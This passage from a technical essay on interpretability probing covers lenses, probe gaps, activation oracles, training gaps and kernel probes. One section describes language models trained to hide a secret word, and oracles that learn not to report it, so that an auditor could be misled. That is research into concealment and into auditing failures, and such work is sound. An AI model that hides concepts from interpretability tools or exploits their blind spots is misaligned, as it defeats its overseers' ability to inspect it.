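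Imitating the output is a drawback when interpreting null results, because a lens can do it without showing the concepts the model uses to reach that output. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) relays the criticism that the tuned lens tends to skip to the final answer on prompts with an unspoken intermediate step.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which is designed to detect such steps. The lens measures how a small change in the activations at one token would change the final activations at that token and all later ones. It averages these effects over 1,000 prompts and uses the resulting matrix in place of all the remaining layers. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) stresses that this matrix comes from the model's own computation, not from training a decoder. The matrix also includes the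 effect on later tokens, which a probe at one token leaves out.

But small effects can cancel when averaged. In the network that computes whether two signs differ, raising x₁ slightly raises the output at (+1, −1) and lowers it by the same amount at (−1, +1). The average effect over the four points is zero, so the lens gives the same reading for every input even though the network computes the concept perfectly. The lens also works only for concepts that a single token can name, and its readings are noisy in roughly the first third of the layers. Barez and colleagues report that in Claude Sonnet 4.5 it is most informative between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth.

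A failure by any of these lenses to find information doesn't support the claim that the information is absent. Each lens replaces the remaining layers with something much simpler, so the family of functions it uses doesn't include what those layers compute.

### The probe gap

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* combines frozen and new weights, because its trained MLP only corrects the activations before the model's own output matrix reads them. The probe gap at a layer is

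Δ = accuracy with the MLP − accuracy of the logit lens

where accuracy is the share of prompts on which the top token is the right answer. The prompts have one-token answers, such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," or "Paris is the capital of". The results for Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, were:

| Prompts | Model itself | Logit lens, best layer | With MLP, best layer | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
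| Sequences | 77.8% | 71.1% | 95.4% | 24.3 |
| Arithmetic | 65.7% | 68.6% | 90.4% | 21.8 |
| Word changes | 62.3% | 51.2% | 64.7% | 13.5 |
| Analogies | 71.6% | 45.1% | 62.9% | 17.7 |
| Geography | 60.1% | 28.0% | 100.0% | 72.0 |

The logit lens scored zero on every kind of prompt up to layer 15, but with the MLP, the probe was already right on 91% of sequences at layer 5. An experimenter who relied on the logit lens would have missed this.

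It is less clear how much of the gap comes from the model. The MLP probe got every geography prompt right while the model missed 40% of them, so some of the facts must have come from the probe. The probe had about 2.4 million weights and trained on 80% of the 564 geography prompts, and the paper's formula for accuracy averages over all the prompts, including those it trained on. Memorisation could therefore explain a good deal of the probe's accuracy, and a control task would show how much.

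Part of a large gap may come from a difference in coordinate systems, although the paper takes such a gap as a sign that the layer encodes the answer nonlinearly. In the paper's own comparison on geography at layer 22, the tuned lens raised accuracy from 26.0% to 69.8% with only a linear correction, so much of what the logit lens missed there could be found without a curved boundary. But the tuned lens did not close the whole gap, since it moved the point where answers first appeared only 2 to 5 layers earlier.

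A different problem appears on the analogies, where the MLP probe's best score was 62.9%, below the model's own 71.6%. If a family of probes contains the function that the later layers compute, some probe in it must do at least as well as the model. Either this family was too narrow or training failed to find a good enough probe in it. The same comparison, on the model's own task, can test any probe that someone claims to have matched to the rest of a model. If the probe does worse than the model, its failures on other concepts can't support a claim that those concepts are absent.

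The paper nonetheless concludes that where the MLP's accuracy is low, the concept is not yet represented and no method of steering can work. (Steering means adding a direction to the activations to change what the model outputs.) For word changes, the MLP didn't reach 50% until layer 19. But in "The opposite of hot is", a probe at the end of the prompt can't find "hot" until the model has moved that information there from an earlier token. The low accuracy before layer 19 may show only that the information was still at the earlier token.

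The study is more convincing about what the model does use. Across 24 concepts with two possible answers each, a higher peak score on the logit lens went with stronger steering, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. This frozen readout predicted behaviour much better than a trained linear probe, which classified the answers with over 93% accuracy at every layer, even though steering at the early layers had no effect.

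### Language models as probes

Activation oracles, a recent kind of decoder, come closer to copying all of the model's remaining layers. An activation oracle is a language model that takes in another model's activations and answers questions about them in ordinary language. The oracles in *Activation Oracles* (2025) are copies of the models they read, with small additions to their weights trained on about a million examples. Unlike a normal probe, an oracle doesn't need new training for each concept.

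In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) took activations from layer 18 of Qwen3-8B and added them to the activations at layer 18 of an oracle made from the same model. The oracle has the same layers after that point as the original model, so it is nearly a matched probe, except that it also reads a question and its training can change the weights only in a limited way. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), oracles that follow the standard recipe receive the activations after their second layer. When the activations come from deeper in the model, such an oracle has more layers left to process them than the model had.

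Bersia and Gaintseva trained copies of Qwen3-8B to play a guessing game in which the model gives hints about a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without saying it. Then they asked three kinds of oracle for the word. The only difference in the oracles' training was which model's activations they had learned from:

| Oracle trained on activations from | Named the secret word |
|---|---|
| The original model | 94% |
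| A model hiding a different word | 71% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% |

The oracle with the most exposure to a word was the worst at naming it. A linear probe on the oracle's layer 33 still identified the word far more often than chance, so the word was still represented there. Removing the trained additions from layers 18 to 23 did the most to bring the word back into the oracle's answers. Bersia and Gaintseva conclude that the oracle had learned not to report it.

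All three oracles have the same architecture and so belong to the same family, which contains a function that names the word 94% of the time. The fall to 35% is therefore due entirely to training. This makes an oracle's failure poor evidence that the later layers couldn't read a concept, however closely its architecture matches theirs. The experiment covers only one model and five words, but one case is enough to show that the inference can fail.

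An oracle's success is also hard to interpret. *Building Better Activation Oracles* warns that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that, which is the same problem a matched probe has near the input. Null results are hard to identify too, because the oracle answers in a sentence that doesn't show how certain it is, and *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that oracles often answer when their confidence is low. An experimenter can get around this by recording the probability that the oracle gives to the right word, as Bersia and Gaintseva did.

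The usual safeguard, a positive control, might not have caught the blind spot. When a model was hiding both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on "leaf" gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the oracle trained on "moon" did the reverse. An auditor who checked the first oracle on "moon" would have found that it worked, and might then have taken the low probability for "leaf" as evidence that the model was not hiding that word.

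## Whether a matched probe can be trained

A matched probe has the capacity to compute whatever the later layers compute, but it still has to learn the right weights, and Bersia and Gaintseva's oracles did not always do so. Concluding from a failed probe that the information is absent therefore requires evidence that the trained probe came close to the best performance its family allows. This evidence is hard to get for a large family, because nobody knows the best performance in advance.

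### Four parts of a probe's loss

In an appendix to *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel and colleagues split a probe's test loss into four parts. Let L be the trained probe's average loss on the test set, and H_q(Y | R) the average loss that the same probe would have over all possible inputs. Adding and subtracting the same quantities gives

L = H(Y | R) + [Hᵥ(Y | R) − H(Y | R)] + [H_q(Y | R) − Hᵥ(Y | R)] + [L − H_q(Y | R)]

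- H(Y | R) is the uncertainty about the concept that would remain for an ideal reader of the activations.
- Hᵥ(Y | R) − H(Y | R) is the expressivity constraint, the loss that comes from limiting the probe to the family V.
- H_q(Y | R) − Hᵥ(Y | R) is the training gap.
- L − H_q(Y | R) is the measurement error, which comes from using a finite test set.

The expressivity constraint can't be negative, because no reader does better than the ideal one. *Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference* (2026) proves that this constraint equals the smallest average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true probabilities that functions in V can approach. The training gap can't be negative either. The measurement error can have either sign, but it shrinks quickly as the number of test examples grows. If a probe's loss has a standard deviation of 1 bit across examples,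 10,000 test examples bring the standard error down to 0.01 bits.

Suppose a yes/no concept is present half the time, and a probe's test loss is 1 bit, no better than a guess. Very different situations can produce this result:

| Situation | H(Y given R) | Expressivity constraint | Training gap | Measurement error | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept missing from the activations | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
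| Present, but no function in V can read it | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Usable, but the probe didn't learn it | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| A mixture | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.62 | −0.02 | 1.00 |

The later layers can't use the concept if it is missing or if no function in V can read it. If the probe just didn't learn to read it, the later layers can still use it, and in the mixture they could extract 0.6 bits. If the prompt determines the concept, a language model's activations almost certainly do too, so H(Y | R) is zero. The test loss then gives only the sum of the expressivity constraint and the training gap, not the size of each. Matching the probe to the model gives the expressivity constraint a useful meaning but doesn't reduce the training gap.

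Pimentel and colleagues expect the training gap to be small for a single attention head. For a family resembling all of BERT, they expect it to be large compared with the expressivity constraint, and warn that the analysis may then be "vacuous". A family that size can compute so much that almost any shortfall would be due to how the probe was trained. They didn't measure the gap for their own probe. They tried 50 configurations of the more powerful parsers but describe only one dropout rate and one stopping rule for the attentional probe. Better training might therefore have found some of the 3.2 bits of information that the attentional probe left over for BERT.

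A training gap is easy to spot when a broad probe family scores worse than a narrower one it contains. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) tested how well probes could predict spatial relations from simple word counts. Logistic regression scored 0.359 on the paper's scale, but an MLP with two hidden layers scored 0.218. The MLP could have computed exactly the same function as the logistic regression, because two ReLU units can pass on any number z as max(0, z) − max(0, −z). In transformers trained only on depth, Jiang's MLP probes for bracket type also scored below the linear probes, by 5.5 points at the last layer. Checking a matched probe for a training gap in this way requires training a simpler probe as well.

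### Retraining a network's own upper layers

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) in effect tested matched probes in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, although they were studying how well features transfer between tasks. They trained an eight-layer image network on about 645,000 photographs from 500 classes. Then they froze its lower layers, gave the upper layers new random weights, and retrained them on the same photographs and classes.

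The retrained layers are a matched probe for the image's class. The original upper layers belong to the same family, and the network reached 62.5% accuracy with them, so a probe in this family can reach that accuracy. When Yosinski and colleagues froze only the first one or two layers, the retrained network did as well as the original. It did worse when they froze the first three to six, especially at four and five, and nearly matched the original when they froze seven. The drop disappeared when they let the lower layers learn too.

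They conclude that neighbouring layers had adapted to each other during training in a way that the upper layers could not relearn alone. The shortfall can't come from a lack of data, since the new layers were trained on every example that the originals had. Most probes are trained on far fewer examples (Klein's had samples of 2,000).

Retraining seven layers worked better than retraining four, so the gap didn't simply grow with the size of the probe. This may be because activations close to the input leave more ways to solve the task. The middle layers became less accurate but didn't fail completely, so the experiment is better evidence that a matched probe will underestimate the V-information than that it will miss a concept the model relies on heavily. The experiment used one kind of convolutional network, and the effect could be larger or smaller in a transformer.

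One remedy is to start the probe from the model's own later layers instead of random weights, similar to how activation oracles are trained. The probe then starts with everything the model currently computes and has to learn only a readout and some adjustments. But training from there may never reach very different weights, so a failure would be better evidence about what the model does now than about what its later layers could do after retraining.

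### Functions that fit in a network but resist training

The two-sign example extends to any number of signs. The parity of k signs is their product, which is +1 if an even number are negative and −1 otherwise. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) states that a network with one hidden layer of k + 1 ReLU units can compute this product exactly. The product depends only on the sum of the signs, which has k + 1 possible values, and a weighted combination of ReLUs can give the right product for each value.

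They then prove that gradient descent fails to find such a network. They score the trained network so that 0 is no better than guessing and −1 is perfect. After noisy gradient descent from Gaussian random weights, the score is almost certainly still within exp(−k/18) of 0, unless a quantity such as the number of steps or the network's width is exponentially large in k.

Gradient descent fails because the gradient carries almost no information about the parity. How much each hidden unit's weights change depends on the correlation between the parity and whether that unit is switched on. For random weights and no constant term, the average square of this correlation is below 6 exp(−k/4). With k = 100 signs, a typical correlation is therefore less than 0.00001, and the weights change almost at random. Getting most of the signs right doesn't help either, because a single wrong sign reverses the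 answer.

For 100,000 steps with noise of variance 1 and a network just wide enough, the theorem applies only when there are at least about 2,000 signs. Experiments show the difficulty with far fewer. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained a network to find the parity of an unknown subset of its inputs. With about 30 inputs, the network did no better than chance, even though it had more than six times as many hidden units as it needed. They also prove that the gradient at any given weights hardly depends on which subset is the right one. Its variance across the possible subsets is at most G²/2ᵈ, where d is the number of inputs and G limits how sensitive the network's output is to its weights. For 30 inputs, 2ᵈ, the number of subsets, is about a billion. The result holds for every architecture, so making a probe wider or deeper doesn't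 remove the problem.

Even so, a null result can still be informative, because the model's later layers also learned by gradient descent. If a probe can't learn a function, the model probably didn't learn it either, unless it had help that the probe lacks. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed that labels for intermediate steps can provide such help. They trained networks to compute the parity of the slopes in several pictures, each showing a line that sloped up or down. As the number of pictures grew, a network trained only on the final answer stopped making progress, even with 20,000 training steps. A network that also got a label for the slope in each picture learned much faster, in a run of only 2,500 steps.

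A language model may get the same kind of help from text that spells out intermediate steps, each of which it learns to predict. A probe usually gets a single label per example, so it could fail to learn a function that the model's layers compute, even with the same architecture and as many examples. This matters less for claims about further training, because later layers retrained with the same labels and method would probably have the same difficulty as the probe.

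The work on parity also supports matching. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues found that two architectures with the same expressive power for a task can differ greatly in how easily gradient descent trains them. They note that a suitable recurrent network can learn the parity of all its inputs. A probe that shares the model's architecture is therefore more likely than an equally powerful generic probe to learn easily what the model learns easily.

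### Encrypted and faint codes

In the worst case, a network could compute with a concept that almost no one could read. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) makes this point with homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it.

RSA, a widely used cipher, can do this for multiplication. In a toy version, one encrypts a number by cubing it and keeping the remainder after division by 33. The number 2 becomes 8, and 4 becomes 31. Multiplying 8 by 31 gives 248, which leaves a remainder of 17. This is also the encryption of the product 2 × 4 = 8, since 8³ = 512 leaves 17. Whoever did the multiplication never needed the original numbers. The key holder can recover the product by raising 17 to the seventh power and again taking the remainder. Fully homomorphic schemes, which date from 2009, allow any algebraic computation and keep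 the result of every step encrypted.

Xu and colleagues use RSA as an example of V-information close to zero, for a family of functions that process ordinary language. But if a model's later layers decrypt the concept, their weights contain the key, and so does one setting of the matched probe's weights. V-information is then high for the matched family, and the expressivity constraint is zero. Learning those weights from labeled examples would still require breaking the cipher. The failure would be entirely a training gap, because V-information depends on the best function in a family, whether or not anyone could find it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) instead proposes a measure of the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. Under this measure, the output of a pseudorandom number generator counts as random even though a short program produced it.

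Lampinen and colleagues point out that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, which "perhaps hints" at a pressure on both brains and networks to use simpler codes. They don't suggest that ordinary networks encrypt their activations. The parity results suggest another reason to doubt that they do, since gradient descent would have to find the encryption scheme before a network could use it. This reasoning wouldn't apply to a network that someone deliberately designed to hide a concept.

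A weighted sum can read a concept even when that concept explains little of the variance in a model's activations. Lampinen and colleagues describe a small network that learned to output two features of its input, an easy one that a weighted sum can compute and a hard one that is highly nonlinear. It output both perfectly on new inputs. The final layer reads both features with a weighted sum, but just before that layer the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the activations and the hard one only about 5%. In the original experiments, from *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), this imbalance remained even after the networks had learned all the features. Training the hard feature first reduced it.

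With such an imbalance, a probe that has a strong weight penalty or stops training early could find the easy feature and miss the fainter, harder one. If each feature lay along a single direction, the probe would need weights about three times as large to read the harder one as confidently, and a penalty on squared weights would be ten times as high. Success on an easy concept is therefore weak evidence that the probe would have found a faint one.

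### What the sampling guarantees leave out

Xu and colleagues give a limit on the error of an estimate from N examples. The part that depends on the family V is four times its Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely the log-probabilities of functions in V can match random signs attached to the examples. Like a control task, Rademacher complexity measures the ability to memorise. If a family can fit any labels on all N examples, the limit is too loose to be useful.

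Even simple families need a lot of data. Xu and colleagues work out the case of linear functions that predict a quantity with Gaussian error. If the inputs, labels and weights all have length at most 1, guaranteeing an error below 0.1 nats (0.14 bits) with 90% probability takes about 99,000 examples in the worst case. A matched probe is much more complex, so its worst-case figure would be higher.

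The guarantee also doesn't cover the training gap. It concerns the lowest loss that any function in V reaches on the sample, and assumes that training reaches that loss. Xu and colleagues write that gradient descent can search V efficiently in practice, but they don't prove it, and a probe with hidden layers can get stuck at a higher loss.

If a linear probe is trained without a weight penalty, its training and test losses can put rough limits on its V-information. On average, Hᵥ(Y | R) lies between the lowest possible training loss and the probe's loss on new data. The lowest training loss can't be higher on average because the function that does best over all inputs is also available on the sample. If a balanced yes/no concept gives a linear probe a training loss of 0.96 bits and a test loss of 1.01, the V-information is probably no more than about 0.04 bits, apart from sampling error.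 The method fails for a large MLP. If the MLP memorises the sample, its training loss is near zero and the upper limit is close to the full bit. If training stops before reaching the lowest possible loss, the training loss gives no valid limit.

### Planting a concept to test the probe

No theorem limits a large probe's training gap, so the experimenter has to run a positive control, which measures how well the probe finds a concept known to be there. For a matched probe, the experimenter should plant that concept in a nonlinear code, because a linear one would test only the easiest part of what the probe has to learn.

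The two-sign example supplies such a code. The experimenter gives every input a random yes/no label, picks two directions among the activations, and adds a signal of strength s, positive or negative, along each. The signs agree for "no" and differ for "yes", with all four combinations equally common. The experimenter then trains the probe exactly as in the real experiment. If the activations already vary along the two directions independently, with a Gaussian spread of 1, the best possible reader gets these accuracies:

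| Signal strength s | Best possible accuracy | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 50% |
| 2 | 96% | 50% |

The linear probe is trained with cross-entropy loss. If a matched probe scores 55% at strength 1, other probes in its family can score much higher. The shortfall comes from training, and the experimenter can measure it.

*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) used graded signals in this way, although it wasn't testing a concept probe. After a test found that some descriptors of a network's training added nothing to conventional measurements, the experimenters planted a known signal at five strengths and reran the whole analysis each time. The test reliably detected the signal only when it was about 7.7 times as strong as what the descriptors showed. The paper therefore says the test could have missed weaker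 signals, and it limits its conclusion to linear signals like the one planted.

How often a test detects a known effect also matters. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested whether deleting features of a small language model harmed its predictions of related words. As a control, the experimenters deleted directions chosen for their effect on those words. The test detected the harm from these deletions for all 110 features at layer 8 but only 79% of 94 features at layer 4, so a null result at layer 4 is weaker evidence than one at layer 8. The experimenters also checked that the control deletions did the expected kind of damage, and they classed features with too few occurrences as untestable instead of counting them as null results.

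*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) measured how fast a loss grows along a direction. Before looking at the result, the experimenters required that their estimator be able to recognise growth to the fourth power. On planted cases with true exponents of 4 and 2, it returned 4.00 and 2.00. When it then returned 2 everywhere on the real data, they could rule out a broken estimator as the reason.

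Instead of designing a code, one can train a model to use the concept. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) tested whether language models can report interventions on their own activations. To make a failure informative, it confirmed that a linear probe could detect the intervention (with 95.8% accuracy on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) and ran the full test on a model trained to report it. An auditor of a screening model could likewise train a copy to use gender and check whether the matched probe finds gender in the copy. This would test the probe on a code that a network learned rather than one the auditor invented, though the copy might encode gender more strongly than the original does.

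Published null results from nonlinear concept probes often rest on checks other than a planted signal. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) looked at ten cases in which adding a vector to a model's activations produced the right answers even though the logit lens couldn't read those answers there. A two-layer MLP probe could read them in five cases, and no decoder could in the other five. A control task exposed six misleading successes, but it can't show whether the probe would have found a hidden answer. *The Geometric Alignment Tax* (2026) goes further and concludes that ProtMamba, a protein model, doesn't encode species-level information "in *any* geometric format". Its evidence includes MLPs of two widths that did no better than a linear probe. Two generic MLPs can't rule out every format, but a planted nonlinear signal would at least show which formats they could have detected.

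### Learning curves and repeated runs

A single loss figure does not show how the loss would change with more data or a larger probe. If test loss is still falling as the number of training examples grows or the hidden layer gets wider, the experiment has not yet measured what the probe family can do. Comparing training and test loss helps locate the problem. If both stay at 1 bit in a probe large enough to memorise the sample, the optimiser is probably stuck. If training loss is near zero and test loss is above 1 bit, the probe has memorised its examples and needs more of them or a stronger penalty.

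A flat learning curve doesn't rule out a lack of data, because a probe for a long parity would also have a flat curve at any number of examples the experimenter could practically collect. Learning curves are therefore most useful alongside planted concepts. If the probe starts to find a planted two-sign code at 5,000 examples but is still at chance on the real concept with 50,000, lack of data is a less likely explanation for the failure.

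Repeated training runs can reveal a probe that got stuck by chance, but they may all fail if they draw their starting weights from the same distribution. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) proves that a network with one hidden layer can learn the parity of all its inputs in a manageable number of steps if its starting weights are random choices of +1 and −1. With Gaussian starting weights and everything else the same, it needs exponentially many steps, so a hundred runs from different Gaussian starting points would all fail. This is a problem for Yetman's suggestion that the failure of every attempted probe is strong evidence of absence. The runs should draw their starting weights from different distributions and ideally use different optimisers, and the experimenter should report the best run on validation data as well as the average.

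Several studies repeat their controls. Jiang trained control probes on shuffled labels, with ten shuffles across three training runs of each model, and *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* refitted its probe 200 times on shuffled labels. These repetitions reduce the risk of a false success, but not the risk that a probe misses a concept.

### Stating how much a probe could have missed

A small test may miss a moderate effect, so a null result doesn't show that there is no effect. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) ran its full procedure on random noise and found that it had to assume a standard deviation in AUROC 1.4 times what the standard formula gives, partly because of cross-validation. With 100 positive and 100 negative examples, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.041. If the same correction applies, a probe needs an AUROC of about 0.59 to pass a test at the 5%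 level, and a probe with a true AUROC of 0.58 would fail more than half the time.

Researchers can estimate in advance whether a test set is large enough to compare two probes. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) repeatedly samples test data and counts how often the difference between the probes is significant. It gives 80% as the usual minimum for a reliable test. However, resampling the test data can't reveal a training gap.

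An ordinary confidence interval has the same limitation. Suppose a matched probe for gender gains 0.00 bits on the test set, with an upper confidence limit of 0.02. That limit applies only to what this trained probe extracts, whereas a claim that gender is absent needs a limit on what any function in V could extract. For a linear probe, the lowest training loss helps to supply one. For a large matched probe, the best substitute comes from planted concepts. The experimenter finds the weakest planted signal that the procedure detects in, say, 95% of runs, and converts its strength into bits. If that is 0.05 bits for a two-sign code, the experimenter can report that the probe would very probably have found gender if the activations had encoded it in a similar way with at least 0.05 bits of usable information.

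The limit's reliability depends on how closely the planted codes match the ones the model might use. A careful experimenter would plant several, including a faint linear code, a two-sign code and one that needs information from more than one token, and report a separate limit for each.

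## How MLP, kernel and low-rank probes compare with a transformer's layers

Most researchers who need a nonlinear probe train a small MLP, a kernel classifier, or a classifier on a low-dimensional projection of the activations instead of copying the model's layers, because these probes are familiar and take little compute. If such a probe can represent the function that the later layers compute, its failure is as informative as the failure of a probe built to match those layers. Whether it can represent that function depends as much on the layers as on the probe.

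### MLP probes

An MLP probe with one hidden layer computes

p = σ(v · φ(W r + b) + c)

where W and b turn the activations r into h hidden units, φ is a nonlinear function such as the ReLU, v weighs the results, c is a constant, and σ squashes the total into a probability. With enough hidden units, this probe can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of activations, so the limits on what it can represent come from h.

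Those limits are easiest to see along a straight line through the activations. Each ReLU unit can bend the probe's score at one point on the line, so h units give at most h + 1 straight pieces. Each piece can cross the threshold between "no" and "yes" at most once, so a probe with 256 hidden units can change its answer at most 257 times along the line.

A transformer's MLP layer has the same form as an MLP probe but is much larger. At a width of 4,096 activations with the standard fourfold hidden layer, it has 16,384 hidden units and about 134 million weights, while a probe with 256 hidden units has about 1 million. The attention layer in the same block typically has another 67 million weights.

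Comparing the totals exaggerates the difference, because half the layer's weights only write its results back into the activations. If W₁ and W₂ are the layer's two matrices and u is a linear readout, then

u · (r + W₂ φ(W₁ r)) = u · r + (W₂ᵀ u) · φ(W₁ r)

W₂ᵀu is a list of 16,384 numbers, which a probe can learn directly. To match this layer followed by a yes/no linear readout, a probe needs 16,384 hidden units and a linear term for the activations that bypass the layer. That takes about 67 million weights, still 64 times as many as the small probe has.

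The same small probe is a much closer match for a small model. Jiang's probes also had 256 hidden units, but their input activations had only 128 dimensions. An MLP hidden layer four times that wide has 512 units, twice as many as the probe.

A probe meant to match an MLP layer needs the same input as well as the same size. Most transformers rescale the activations before each MLP layer, dividing them by a measure of their overall magnitude. A probe that reads the raw activations can use this magnitude, which isn't available to the MLP layer, and can only approximate the division. Applying the model's own normalisation first solves both problems. The experimenter also has to take the activations after the block's attention layer has added its output, because the MLP layer's input includes that output.

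If a well-trained probe with 256 hidden units fails on these inputs, the layer's MLP would need more than 256 units to compute the concept. Few concepts are likely to need that many, since even the parity of 100 signs takes only 101. So for a single MLP layer, the probe's training is usually a bigger concern than its size. This doesn't hold for attention, which reads other tokens, or for several layers in sequence. Two hidden layers of 256 units each can produce a function with about 66,000 straight pieces along a line, while a single layer of 512 units can produce only 513.

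### Layers that multiply

Many current models use a different kind of MLP layer, called SwiGLU, which Shazeer proposed in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that have it. The layer computes

W₂ (Swish(G r) ⊗ U r), where Swish(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The matrices G and U each project the activations, and ⊗ multiplies the two projections entry by entry. Because the MLP has three matrices instead of two, Shazeer made the hidden layer a third smaller to keep the number of weights the same, which gives about 10,900 hidden units at a width of 4,096.

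Two of these units can multiply two activations exactly. Since Swish(z) − Swish(−z) = z,

Swish(x₁) · x₂ + Swish(−x₁) · (−x₂) = x₁x₂

This is the product that solves the two-sign example. If both projections read the same number z, the result is z².

A ReLU probe can only approximate x² with straight pieces. If it joins n + 1 evenly spaced points on the curve between −1 and 1, the largest error is 1/n², so ten pieces come within 0.01. Outside that range the probe stays straight while x² keeps curving upward. These errors rarely matter for a yes/no concept, because the probe only has to put examples on the right side of a boundary. A ReLU probe can therefore come close to what one gated layer computes. A probe with a gated hidden layer of the same width could compute the layer's function exactly, but it would have about 89 million weights.

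*GLU Variants Improve Transformer* also describes a bilinear layer, which multiplies the two projections without the Swish. Matching a probe to a model with such layers would be much easier, because a linear readout of a bilinear layer is a weighted sum of squares and products of activations. A quadratic probe can represent it whatever the layer's weights are. At a width of 4,096, the probe needs about 8.4 million coefficients for these terms. That is a lot to estimate, but fitting them by logistic regression is still a convex problem, as it is for a linear probe.

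Researchers already train probes of this form. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) starts from a linear probe and adds all products of two activations, then of three, up to a chosen degree:

score = c + Σ wᵢ rᵢ + Σ Aᵢⱼ rᵢ rⱼ + …

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses a version that stops at degree 2 to look for signs of deception in language models. With SwiGLU the match is only approximate, because Swish is not a polynomial. The match also gets worse with depth, because each further bilinear layer doubles the possible degree. Matching three in a row takes a polynomial of degree 8, which has far too many coefficients to fit at this width.

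Before using a polynomial as a probe, one can measure how well it imitates a particular layer. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026) does this for GPT-2 small, whose MLP layers have no gates. For each layer, it fits the best linear approximation to the layer's output, then fits polynomials of degree 2 to 7 to the remaining error. The polynomials use only the 50 directions in which the activations vary most, and they are tested on the 30% of tokens held out from fitting. A good fit would be encouraging but would not guarantee a match for every concept, because a faint concept can lie outside those 50 directions or in a part of the output too small to affect the average error.

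### The kernel trick

A kernel probe gets the effect of such products without computing each one. It compares the activations r with every training example rₙ and adds up the results:

score(r) = Σ βₙ κ(rₙ, r) + c

The kernel κ measures how similar two lists of activations are, and training chooses one coefficient βₙ for each example. Many kernels equal the dot product of two longer lists of features, κ(r, r′) = Φ(r) · Φ(r′). With such a kernel, the probe is a linear probe on the features Φ(r), but there is no need to compute those features explicitly.

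Take the polynomial kernel κ(r, r′) = (r · r′)² and the two signs. Multiplying out the square gives

(x₁x₁′ + x₂x₂′)² = x₁²x₁′² + 2x₁x₂x₁′x₂′ + x₂²x₂′²

which is the dot product of the features (x₁², √2 x₁x₂, x₂²) for each point. The middle feature encodes whether the signs agree. If the four points are the training examples, the kernel is 4 between two points that are both "agree" or both "differ", and 0 otherwise. With β = +1 for the points where the signs differ and −1 for those where they agree, the score is +8 when they differ and −8 when they agree.

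Unlike a linear probe, though, this kernel can't read x₁ on its own, because reversing the signs of all the activations doesn't change any of its features. Adding a constant, as in (r · r′ + 1)², restores the linear features. So a nonlinear family doesn't always contain the linear one, and a null result from a kernel probe doesn't necessarily mean that a weighted sum of the activations would fail too.

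The radial-basis, or Gaussian, kernel is

κ(r, r′) = exp(−γ ‖r − r′‖²)

The kernel's value is 1 when the two lists are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart, faster when γ is larger. Each training example adds a bump to the score around its own position, upward if its β is positive and downward if it is negative. The width of the bumps, called the bandwidth, shrinks as γ grows. This kernel has infinitely many features, and for any labelling of distinct training examples, some choice of coefficients reproduces the labels.

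### What limits a kernel probe

A kernel probe trained on 2,000 examples has 2,000 coefficients and a constant, whatever its kernel, so counting parameters says little about what it can learn. The bandwidth and the penalty on large scores matter much more. For a kernel probe trained with squared error and a penalty λ, statisticians measure capacity by the effective number of parameters,

Σ μᵢ / (μᵢ + λ)

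where the μᵢ are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities between all pairs of training examples. At one extreme, the bumps are so narrow that each example resembles only itself, and every μᵢ is 1. At the other, they are so wide that all examples look alike, and one eigenvalue is 2,000 while the rest are 0. The same 2,000 coefficients then amount to:

| Bumps | λ = 0.01 | λ = 1 | λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
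| Extremely narrow | 1,980 | 1,000 | 20 |
| Extremely wide | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The narrow bumps memorise the training examples and predict nothing about new ones, and the wide ones give almost every input the same score. In a space with many dimensions, the range of useful widths can be small. If 4,096 activations vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, the squared distance between two typical inputs is about 8,192. With γ = 1/8,192 their similarity is 0.37, but with a γ ten times larger it is 0.00005.

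With no penalty and unlimited data, a radial-basis probe could approximate nearly any function, so its V-information would equal the mutual information. Its limits come entirely from the bandwidth, the penalty and the amount of data, none of which corresponds to anything in a transformer layer. An experimenter who reports a null result from a kernel probe should therefore name the kernel and its settings, and give the best result over a range of settings.

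The kernel's features are also fixed before training, while an MLP layer's features depend on its weights. One could build a kernel from the hidden units of the model's next layer, κ(r, r′) = φ(W₁ r) · φ(W₁ r′), but a probe with this kernel is only a linear probe on those units. It tests what can be read linearly from them with the layer's current weights, not what the layer could compute with other weights.

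### The radial-basis kernel and self-attention

A kernel can come closer to matching a transformer if some of its weights are learned. White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, started from the linear structural probe, which learns a matrix B such that the distance between B rᵢ and B rⱼ approximates the number of links between words i and j in the syntax tree. They replaced the ordinary distance with one derived from a kernel:

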